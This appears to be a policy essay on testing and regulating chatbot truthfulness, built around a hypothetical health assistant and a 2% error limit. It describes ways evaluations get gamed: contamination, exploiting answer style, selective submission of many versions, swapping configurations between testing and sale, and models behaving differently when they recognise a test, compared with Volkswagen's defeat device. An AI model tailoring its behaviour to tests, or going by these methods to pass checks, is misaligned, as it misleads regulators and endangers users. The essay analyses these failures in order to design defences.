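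Testers can look for contamination by comparing a system's results on old and new questions. A worse result on the new ones doesn't prove contamination. For example, GPT-5's hallucination rate quadrupled on Das and colleagues' new legal questions, although nobody had rigged either set. Running several systems on both sets helps. If they all do worse on the new questions, those questions are probably harder. If only one does, it may have been trained on the old ones.

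#### Clues in the answers

A model can also learn to recognise correct answers by their form. TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, originally called for free-text answers, but many researchers use its multiple-choice version. Its developers explain in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that several wrong options are often paraphrases of each other, so a model can do much better than chance by picking the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple procedure could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. TruthfulQA's developers responded with a version that offers only two options.

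The two-option version has a milder flaw, which is that an answer's style partly reveals whether it is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple statistical classifier that is given only the answers and uses six features of their style, such as length, hedging and negation. It correctly sorts 68.9% of them into true and false, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the true answers, 25% open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The same features work better on MedHallu, a benchmark of medical hallucinations, where the classifier's AUROC is 0.82, compared with 0.72 on TruthfulQA.

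This is evidence that a model could score well without knowing the facts, but not that any model has done so. When the researchers removed 314 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs of answers, the classifier did little better than chance, but the ranking of 14 language models stayed much the same, so style probably hadn't determined it. A developer facing a fine would have more reason to exploit stylistic clues. Grading the assistant's free-text answers would remove the clues in the options, but a developer could still tune the assistant's style to suit the grader.

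### Reporting the best of many attempts

In March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena. According to Singh and colleagues, the site let a few companies test many versions and publish only the score they preferred. The highest of several scores is usually partly luck, so it tends to overstate how good the chosen version is.

The researchers entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck alone could matter. The entries scored 1069 and 1052. This difference was within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

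The researchers could not see the private scores, so they could not establish how much Meta gained. Their simulation doesn't settle the size of the effect either, since they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. Many of them also work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena. However, the basic problem is arithmetic and does not depend on their estimates.

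Like a retest, each extra version is another chance to pass by luck. If a company submits 27 versions with a true error rate of exactly 2%, and each has a 3.8% chance of passing the strict test on new questions, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.038)²⁷ ≈ 65%.

To bring this back to 5%, the regulator would have to cut the errors it allows from 12 to 7. An honest company that submitted a single assistant with an error rate of 1% would then fail 78% of the time. Limiting the number of attempts is fairer. Singh and colleagues recommend a public cap, for example three versions at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Neither measure would work if the questions were public, because a company could privately test hundreds of versions before submitting one.

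### Testing one product and selling another

Meta's best-known entry on the Arena was an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the Arena's operator, LMArena, later published more than 2,000 comparisons with it. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that LMArena ranked the version Meta released below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

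The health assistant's developer could do something similar without training a second model. It could let the assistant reason for a minute before each test answer, or have another model check every reply, and then drop the extra step in the public version to save money. A company might do this innocently, if its engineers test the best configuration and its finance department later chooses a cheaper one. A certificate should therefore cover these settings too.

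### Hedging and choosing the questions

An assistant can avoid errors by refusing to answer, which is why the 2% limit needs a second limit on needless refusals. Hedging is harder to limit. "Some experts believe antibiotics may not help with a cold" contains no false statement, but it suggests that the matter is in doubt when it isn't. If users know the assistant is well informed, they can take its claim to be unsure as evidence that the question is open, which can mislead them as much as a wrong answer. A test should therefore include settled questions and accept only plain answers to them. Hedges may also never reach the user, for instance if another program drops them when summarising the answer.

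A company that chooses the test questions has less need for these methods. Chinese providers, for example, build their own question banks. A health assistant that exceeds the 2% limit in real use could pass a test with fewer questions about drug interactions. The company could defend each question it included, and the regulator would have to notice the ones it left out. Companies know their products well and should be able to propose questions, but an independent tester should choose the final set.

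### When a system recognises the test

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models often recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its error rate in the test may differ from its error rate in use, and asking more questions will not correct the difference.

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real situations. The models had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant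 difference, but describing the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

These were tests of safe behaviour by AI agents, so the results may not carry over to factual questions. If they do, hiding a question's purpose would matter more than hiding that it is part of a test. A tester could mix the 1,000 health questions with requests to draft letters or plan meals, so that a model is less likely to infer what the graders will check. But the law would still be public, so models would presumably learn about the 2% limit from their training data.

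### The Volkswagen case

Car makers faced fixed, predictable tests long before AI companies did. To sell a new model in the European Union, a manufacturer must submit a prototype for approval, and for many years the emissions tests took place only in a laboratory. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) describes how Volkswagen defeated such tests with software in 11 million diesel cars worldwide. The software detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and activated the controls on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. In normal driving the controls were much less effective, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the American standard, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement from California's air regulator, CARB.

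Independent researchers found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Repeating the laboratory test could not have exposed the software. The European Commission's own research centre had reported in 2011 that cars emitted significantly more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, but regulators did not overhaul the system until after the scandal broke in 2015.

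Cheating software was only part of the problem, because manufacturers could also widen the gap between official and real emissions by making the most of whatever the test procedure allowed. Between 2001 and 2016, the official carbon dioxide figures for new European cars fell by almost 31%, but estimated emissions on the road fell by only 9%. The road figure went from about 7% above the official one to 40% above it. For AI products too, gradual tailoring to the test is probably a more common danger than outright fraud.

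Regulators responded by making the tests less predictable and adding checks after approval. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that, to look for "defeat devices", it might test any vehicle under conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use, in addition to the standard cycles (EPA, 2015). The EU introduced a new laboratory test and a road test, and required member states to check cars already in use. It also gave the Commission power to test cars, withdraw approvals and impose penalties, and allowed interested third parties to run their own tests.

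The auditors warned that manufacturers might optimise for the new road test too, which would leave emissions high in conditions outside the test's limits. They suggested testing cars beyond those limits. They also expected the cost to deter many third parties from running tests. Manufacturers recalled more than 10 million vehicles for repairs, but the limited data available suggest that this had only a small effect on nitrogen oxide emissions.

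Testing a chatbot in ordinary use is much cheaper than road-testing a car, since anyone with an account can ask it questions. But AI is harder to regulate in another respect, because a language model may learn to treat test questions differently without anyone intending it, whereas someone at Volkswagen had to write the software that recognised the emissions test. A ban that applied only to deliberate cheating would not cover such a model.

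### Defences

#### Secret and rotating questions

Hidden questions prevent a developer from training on the test or privately trying several versions of a model and submitting the one that scores best. But if the tester sends the questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. To guard against this, the tester can either run the model on its own machines, which requires the developer to hand it over, or use each question only once. New questions have to be as hard as the old ones, or a developer could pass because that year's questions were easier. The tester can check this by giving both sets to a few reference systems that it keeps unchanged.

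In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside experts can supply a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and developers can submit models for testing on it. NIST plans a public leaderboard with each model's name and the uncertainty of its scores, and eventually wants hundreds of tests. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, one aim is to reduce the risk that developers optimise for known benchmarks.

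NIST's AITE programme could provide the infrastructure for a hidden truthfulness test, but it does not offer one yet. It began with three tests, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. At that point it had results from only one model. Participation is voluntary. NIST's *FAQs* list language processing as a later subject and warn that a model may perform differently on new data and tasks. Developers submit their own models, so the programme cannot establish that the public receives the system that was tested.

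#### Buying the product

A tester can check how a product answers ordinary customers by buying it as one. To test a health assistant, it could open 100 accounts and ask ten questions from each over several weeks, phrased as patients would phrase them. This would make it hard for the company to recognise the test or substitute a better configuration. Many terms of service restrict automated use, so the tester would need legal permission. The tester should also record the date of each answer, because the company may update the product partway through.

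These purchases would not reveal everything. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may answer a long-standing user differently from a new one. A model might also recognise a question as artificial regardless of how it is sent.

#### Sampling real use

Answers the assistant has already given to real users avoid that problem, because it was not being tested when it gave them. The regulator could have the company log every conversation as it happens, and could then choose a random sample for independent graders to read, with personal details removed. User reports, which Evans and colleagues would send to an adjudicator, help find serious failures, but they cannot provide an error rate because people report only the mistakes they notice.

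Suppose the assistant makes 30 errors on 3,000 test questions and 25 in 1,000 real conversations. The error rates, 1% in testing and 2.5% in real use, differ by far more than chance would explain, but real users may ask harder questions. The tester can check by asking the assistant the same 1,000 real questions under test conditions. If its error rate stays near 2.5%, the original test questions were too easy. If the rate falls to 1%, the assistant is behaving differently in tests, provided the company has not updated it since the real conversations took place.

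#### Penalties

American law forbids certifying a car that has a defeat device, however low its emissions in the laboratory. An AI rule could similarly void a pass if the company tested a configuration it doesn't sell or made the product respond differently to testers. The penalty for cheating should be larger than the one for exceeding the 2% limit, since otherwise a company that expects to fail has little to lose by cheating. Investigators could look for evidence in hidden instructions, lists of testers' accounts and records of which versions the company tried.

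If a model has learned the difference by itself, there may be no such evidence and no one to blame. The regulator could still withdraw the certificate when the error rate in real use is clearly above the limit, and reserve fines for companies that caused or concealed the difference.

### The cost of secrecy

A developer cannot easily contest questions it has not seen, and answer keys contain mistakes, as SimpleQA's did. If 1% of a hidden key were wrong, an assistant that answered those questions correctly would lose half of its 2% allowance. Publication also helped outsiders find the flaws in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice versions. If the questions had been secret, a company might have failed because of those flaws without learning why.

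Letting the company see and appeal every failed answer would reduce the unfairness, but the regulator would then have to retire those questions. An assistant near the limit fails about 20 questions in 1,000, so this would use up only a small part of the bank. The replacements would have to be as hard as the retired questions, or the bank would become easier over time. Independent physicians bound to confidentiality could check the remaining questions, including those the assistant passed.

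## Ways to build a legal requirement around these measurements

How precise a truthfulness measurement must be depends on how a government uses it. A measurement too rough to justify banning a product may still justify inspecting it. Governments have barely begun to choose between these uses. Xu (2026), in *Regulating Hallucination Risks in Large Language Models Across Their Lifecycle*, finds that neither the EU nor China has a legal response aimed specifically at hallucination. The table lists eight possible uses, roughly from most to least demanding.

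| Legal use | Precision needed | Cost of a wrong verdict | Who usually pays for testing | Weaknesses it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit for market access | Very high | A dangerous product goes on sale, or a good one stays off the market | The company | Almost none |
| Limit for one stated use | High | The same, but for fewer users | The company | No coverage of other uses |
| Comparison with people or an earlier system | High | A worse service replaces a better one, or the reverse | The company or the buyer | Errors that affect both sides equally |
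| Safe harbour | High | An injured user loses a remedy, or a careful company loses protection | The company | Narrow coverage, if the protection is equally narrow |
| Substantiation of advertised figures | As high as the claim | Buyers are misled, or an honest advertiser pays a penalty | The advertiser | Narrow coverage, if the advertisement admits it |
| Disclosure under a standard method | Moderate | Buyers choose the worse product | The company | Biases that affect all products alike |
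| Evidence of negligence | Moderate | A victim gets nothing, or a blameless company pays | The parties to the case | Gaps that other evidence can fill |
| Monitoring with a duty to correct | Low | An unnecessary investigation, or a late correction | The company or the regulator | Small samples and incomplete reports |

### Limits for market access

The EU already sets fixed accuracy limits for diagnostic tests, which are imperfect measurements. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) requires a first-line laboratory test for HIV antibodies to identify all of at least 500 infected samples and to give a correct negative result for at least 99.5% of at least 5,000 blood donors. The rule is stricter about missed infections, presumably because a second test can correct a false alarm, while someone with a missed infection may go untreated and infect others.

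If the infected samples were random, detecting all 500 would show with 95% confidence that the test misses fewer than 0.6% of infections. But manufacturers must deliberately include rare subtypes and different stages of disease, so the requirement works more like a search for weaknesses than an estimate of the error rate in use. The donor rule makes no allowance for chance, so a test that wrongly flags exactly 0.5% of healthy donors passes slightly more than half the time, and one that wrongly flags 0.7% passes about 5% of the time.

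A regulator of chatbots could learn more from the procedures than from these numbers. Manufacturers must compare a new test directly with a state-of-the-art one. When the two tests disagree, the manufacturer must try to resolve the discrepancy with another method, the patient's medical history or a later sample. Manufacturers must also choose uninfected samples that represent the people the test is for, and check each new batch before release. Under the European Commission's *Common specifications*, a manufacturer can depart from such rules if it shows that its own solution is at least as safe and effective.

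The analogy is limited because further testing can usually show whether someone has HIV, but it cannot settle a question that physicians disagree on. The regulation also counts a false alarm only if it recurs when the laboratory repeats the test. That would be too lenient for the health assistant, because a patient usually sees an answer only once. A fixed limit is therefore easier to defend for a narrow product than for a general chatbot.

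### Comparison with people or an earlier system

A regulator that doesn't know what error rate to demand could require the assistant to do no worse than the service it replaces, such as a nurses' telephone line. Mistakes in the reference answers then matter less, because they affect both sides' scores. But the test needs more questions than a test against a fixed error rate. If the nurses and the assistant are each wrong 2% of the time, showing that the assistant is less than one percentage point worse takes between 4,000 and 5,000 answers from each side, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing the assistant and a 5% risk of wrongly failing it.

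The comparison can also be unfair if people and machines express themselves differently. When Norman and colleagues ran automatic hallucination metrics on medical answers, a physician's answers scored considerably worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, mainly because the physician's contained a higher density of factual claims. The physician had also cited no sources. A fair comparison would need graders who judge whether the advice is true, regardless of its style.

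### Published and advertised figures

A disclosure requirement leaves the decision to buyers and has the company measure its error rate by a standard method and publish the result, much as food manufacturers publish nutrient values. Under the American system described in the FDA's *Guide for Developing and Using Data Bases for Nutrition Labeling* (1998), the manufacturer is responsible for the values on the label and chooses how to obtain them. To check a label, the FDA blends 12 packages into one sample and analyses it. Added vitamins must reach 100% of the declared amount, and naturally occurring ones 80%. Calories, fat, sugars and sodium may exceed the declared amount by up to 20%.

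These tolerances allow for natural variation but give manufacturers no leeway on ingredients they add. OFW Law's *Declaring Small Amounts of Nutrients and Dietary Ingredients on Nutrition Labels* quotes the rule that makes a food "misbranded" if it falls below the 80% level. The rule also bars regulators from acting on a shortfall smaller than the normal variability of the laboratory method. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) uses three blended samples of four packages each and applies a 20% tolerance to their average.

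Manufacturers decide how much risk of a wrong label to take. In one of the FDA's examples, analysing eight blended samples instead of 144 cuts the cost from $108,000 to $6,000 at 1997 prices but increases that risk.

A 20% tolerance would be impractical for error rates. Testers can cheaply average out differences between packages by blending them, but they have to check chatbot answers one by one. A tester would need about 14,500 answers to distinguish a true error rate of 2% from one of 2.4%, with a 5% risk of each wrong verdict. Checking them would cost about $1.2 million at $85 per answer, the professional fact-checking price used earlier. Broad bands, such as "under 1%", "1% to 3%" and "over 3%", would be cheaper to verify and would give buyers a fairer idea of the measurement's precision.

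A company needs only as much evidence for an advertised figure as the claim implies. If it advertises "18 errors on 1,000 questions", it must have run that test honestly, while a claim that errors are extremely rare needs far more evidence. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, although Pieces Technologies paid none when it settled over its advertised hallucination rate. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the settlement lasts five years and that the attorney general can end it after one year on request. A company can avoid having to provide evidence by advertising no figure, so a rule requiring evidence for advertised figures works best alongside mandatory disclosure.

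### Safe harbours and negligence

A safe harbour protects companies that follow an approved method. For example, while the FDA reviews a submitted database of nutrient values, it does not expect to take action against labels that use those values. If it finds errors, it intends to work with the manufacturer to correct them. The EU's rules for diagnostic tests included a temporary safe harbour. Until July 2024, regulators presumed that products meeting the previous specifications, from 2002, also met the new performance requirements.

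Legal protection for companies whose AI systems pass a truthfulness test gives them a good reason to test, but if a system passes when it should have failed, an injured patient could be left without compensation. A regulator could limit the damage by protecting the company only against fines, not patients' claims, and only for the uses tested. The protection should also end for any specific error once the company learns of it.

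In a negligence case, a court has to decide whether the company should have prevented a particular falsehood. Evans and colleagues suggest comparing the statement with what similar systems would have said in the same situation. Their example is an AI salesperson that claims a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one type. The claim is negligent if almost all other AI systems selling hats would have been significantly more truthful, for instance by saying "I don't know".

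This comparison works badly if one product dominates the market or if every seller has the same incentive to exaggerate. An overall error rate can still help a court judge how careful the company was. But a company that ignored a known fault should not be excused because its error rate is low, and a high rate does not prove that a particular answer caused an injury. Small tests are acceptable as evidence because each side can challenge them, but patients may not be able to afford their own.

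### Evaluation before and after release

Monitoring with a duty to correct can rely on rough measurements, because later samples may catch what earlier ones missed. But it cannot prevent the first injuries, so Evans and colleagues discuss combining checks before and after release. A certifier would examine the system before release, and would need full access to it and a way to ensure that the company deploys the version that passed. After release, an adjudicator would use conversation records to judge statements that people challenge, and would need the power to impose penalties.

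Evans and colleagues also suggest independent organisations, similar to consumer-protection groups, that would try to make products already on the market state falsehoods and would publish the results. These testers could expose a company that had substituted a different version, or take cases to the adjudicator.

They also suggest searching a system's first few hundred conversations for falsehoods, with users' consent, even if nobody has complained. For the health assistant, this would provide an early warning but not a final judgment. A sample of 300 answers would have to contain 11 errors, or 3.7%, to establish with 95% confidence that the true error rate is above 2%.

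Certification could be voluntary, or a condition for selling in an app store, an industry or a country. To keep costs down, a government could set the standard and license competing private regulators to enforce it. But companies that can choose their regulator have a reason to choose the most lenient one.

Scale is a more serious problem for these proposals. If an adjudicator used a grading model to check every statement from a fairly accurate assistant, most of its flags would be false alarms. Evans and colleagues would use inexpensive checks first and reserve thorough investigation for uncertain or contested cases. Starting with complaints would also make a much larger share of the flags correct. If half the challenged answers are false, a model with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity would be right about 97% of the time when it flags one. A regulator would still need random samples to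 estimate the assistant's overall error rate.

Evans and colleagues recommend trying such institutions in a narrow field first, because a badly designed system could do serious harm. They also warn that the expected penalty for cheating has to exceed the cost of complying, or the rules will mainly burden honest companies.

### The accuracy paradox

Li and colleagues argue that regulators who focus on accuracy misidentify the harm. As a system improves, users come to trust each answer because most are right, and they stop checking. Li and colleagues add that even a 0.1% error rate is a serious problem in medicine or law, because users cannot tell which answers are wrong. Accuracy rules might also push developers towards safe, mainstream answers, which would narrow the range of views people encounter. And a system can manipulate users by how it selects and frames information, without stating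 anything false.

The argument about trust is partly right, because a more accurate assistant can mislead users more often if they become less careful. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 3% of its answers and users notice half the errors, so 1.5% of answers mislead them. If a better assistant is wrong in 2% of its answers but users notice only a tenth of the errors, 1.8% of answers mislead them. But an assistant that is wrong in 1% of its answers cannot mislead users with false statements in more than 1% of them, even if nobody checks anything. A large enough gain in accuracy therefore always outweighs the effect of less careful checking, at least per answer. Total harm could still rise if people used the assistant more often or for riskier decisions, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that extra trust could make rare falsehoods more damaging.

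Much of the evidence Li and colleagues cite for the wider harms is about AI use in general, not the effects of accuracy rules. In one study they describe, 293 authors wrote stories with or without AI help. The AI-assisted stories were more alike, but a less accurate AI might have had the same effect.

Li and colleagues propose that systems express uncertainty, draw on more varied sources and present conflicting views. They also suggest "pluralism audits" and "epistemic impact assessments", which would examine how a system affects what people know and believe. Testers can already measure whether a system expresses uncertainty when it should, but there is no agreed way to score pluralism, so a pluralism score would be a poor basis for a fine. A regulator could instead require companies to publish such assessments. Li and colleagues accept that accuracy is useful for finding plain errors. Their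 argument supports adding other requirements, but it is a weak reason to abandon the 2% limit.

### Open benchmarks

Norman and colleagues want hallucination benchmarks to be repeatable, open and designed with experts in each field. Developers could then test their own models during development instead of repeatedly submitting them to a public leaderboard. In 2015, for example, one research team submitted 200 models to an image-recognition contest, more than all its competitors combined. Norman and colleagues would publish the questions, code and scores. They compare published error rates to the side effects listed on medicine labels.

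They answer the objection that experts are too expensive by noting that many companies can share expert-written questions and reuse them for later models. They doubt the market will supply such questions, because a company that paid for them would also help its competitors.

Publishing a compliance test in full would be a mistake, because it would make the test easy to game. A regulator could instead publish the method, sources, grading instructions and retired questions, and keep the current questions secret. Developers could still practise, and outsiders could still look for flaws. Reuse also saves less in medicine than in more stable fields, because experts have to revise the answers whenever guidelines change.

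### A protocol for the health assistant

A regulator could combine a limit that systems must meet before entering the market with monitoring after release. The table gives one possible protocol and marks which choices are technical and which are political.

| Part | Choice | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Material falsehoods in at most 2% of answers, and severely harmful ones in at most 0.1% | Political |
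| Target population | All health questions users ask, in every language the company offers | Political |
| Sample | Random questions from real use, sent through ordinary accounts, until there are 1,570 answers to grade | Technical |
| Standard of truth | Named guidelines and medicine labels in force on a fixed date, with disputed questions reported separately | Political in the choice of sources, technical in their use |
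| Grader check | Two physicians grade each answer separately and a third settles disagreements. Planted errors show how many they miss | Technical |
| Counting rule | Answers with at least one material falsehood, divided by all graded answers | Political in defining "material", otherwise technical |
| Refusal limit | The assistant declines at most 5% of the questions that experts think it should answer | Political |
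| Decision rule | A pass requires no more than 22 errors | Political in the accepted risks, technical in the calculation |
| Retest trigger | A change that could affect answers, or at least 21 errors in a quarterly sample of 1,000 | Technical in detecting changes, political in the tolerance |
| Appeal | The company can contest any failed answer, and the same panel rechecks a random sample of accepted ones | Political |

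A new product has no user questions to sample, so the company could run a supervised trial with volunteers or use questions from a similar service. If the volunteers are unusually healthy or well-educated, the regulator should repeat the test soon after release.

The pass mark of 22 is right only if the physicians notice every error. If they catch only 90% of the planted errors, the regulator should lower it to 19. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would still pass about 92% of the time. At the original pass mark, 42 or more errors would show a violation with 95% confidence. A result from 23 to 41 would be inconclusive, so it would lead to neither a fine nor permission to launch. The company could then take a larger test under rules fixed in advance.

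The initial test is too small to show that the rate of severe falsehoods is below the 0.1% limit. Even if none of the 1,570 answers contained one, the true rate could be almost 0.2%. Four quarterly samples of 1,000 answers each would be enough if they contained no severe falsehoods, but proving a violation would take nine severe falsehoods. The company should have to correct each one as soon as it learns of it, because nobody should wait for nine dangerous answers before acting.

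The quarterly trigger can be looser than the pass mark because it leads only to another full test. An assistant with a 3% error rate would set it off about 97% of the time, and one with a 1% error rate almost never would. A regulator could lower the trigger to catch smaller increases, but this would cause more unnecessary retests.

At $85 per answer checked, the initial test costs about $133,000 and a year of quarterly samples costs $340,000. This price is based on fact-checkers' rates, and physicians would probably charge more. Spread over every answer the assistant gives in the first year, the total is about four cents per answer for an assistant that answers a million questions a month, but almost $4 for one that answers 10,000, which could put a small company out of business. To spread the cost more fairly, the regulator could base fees on use or pay for small companies' tests from public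 funds.
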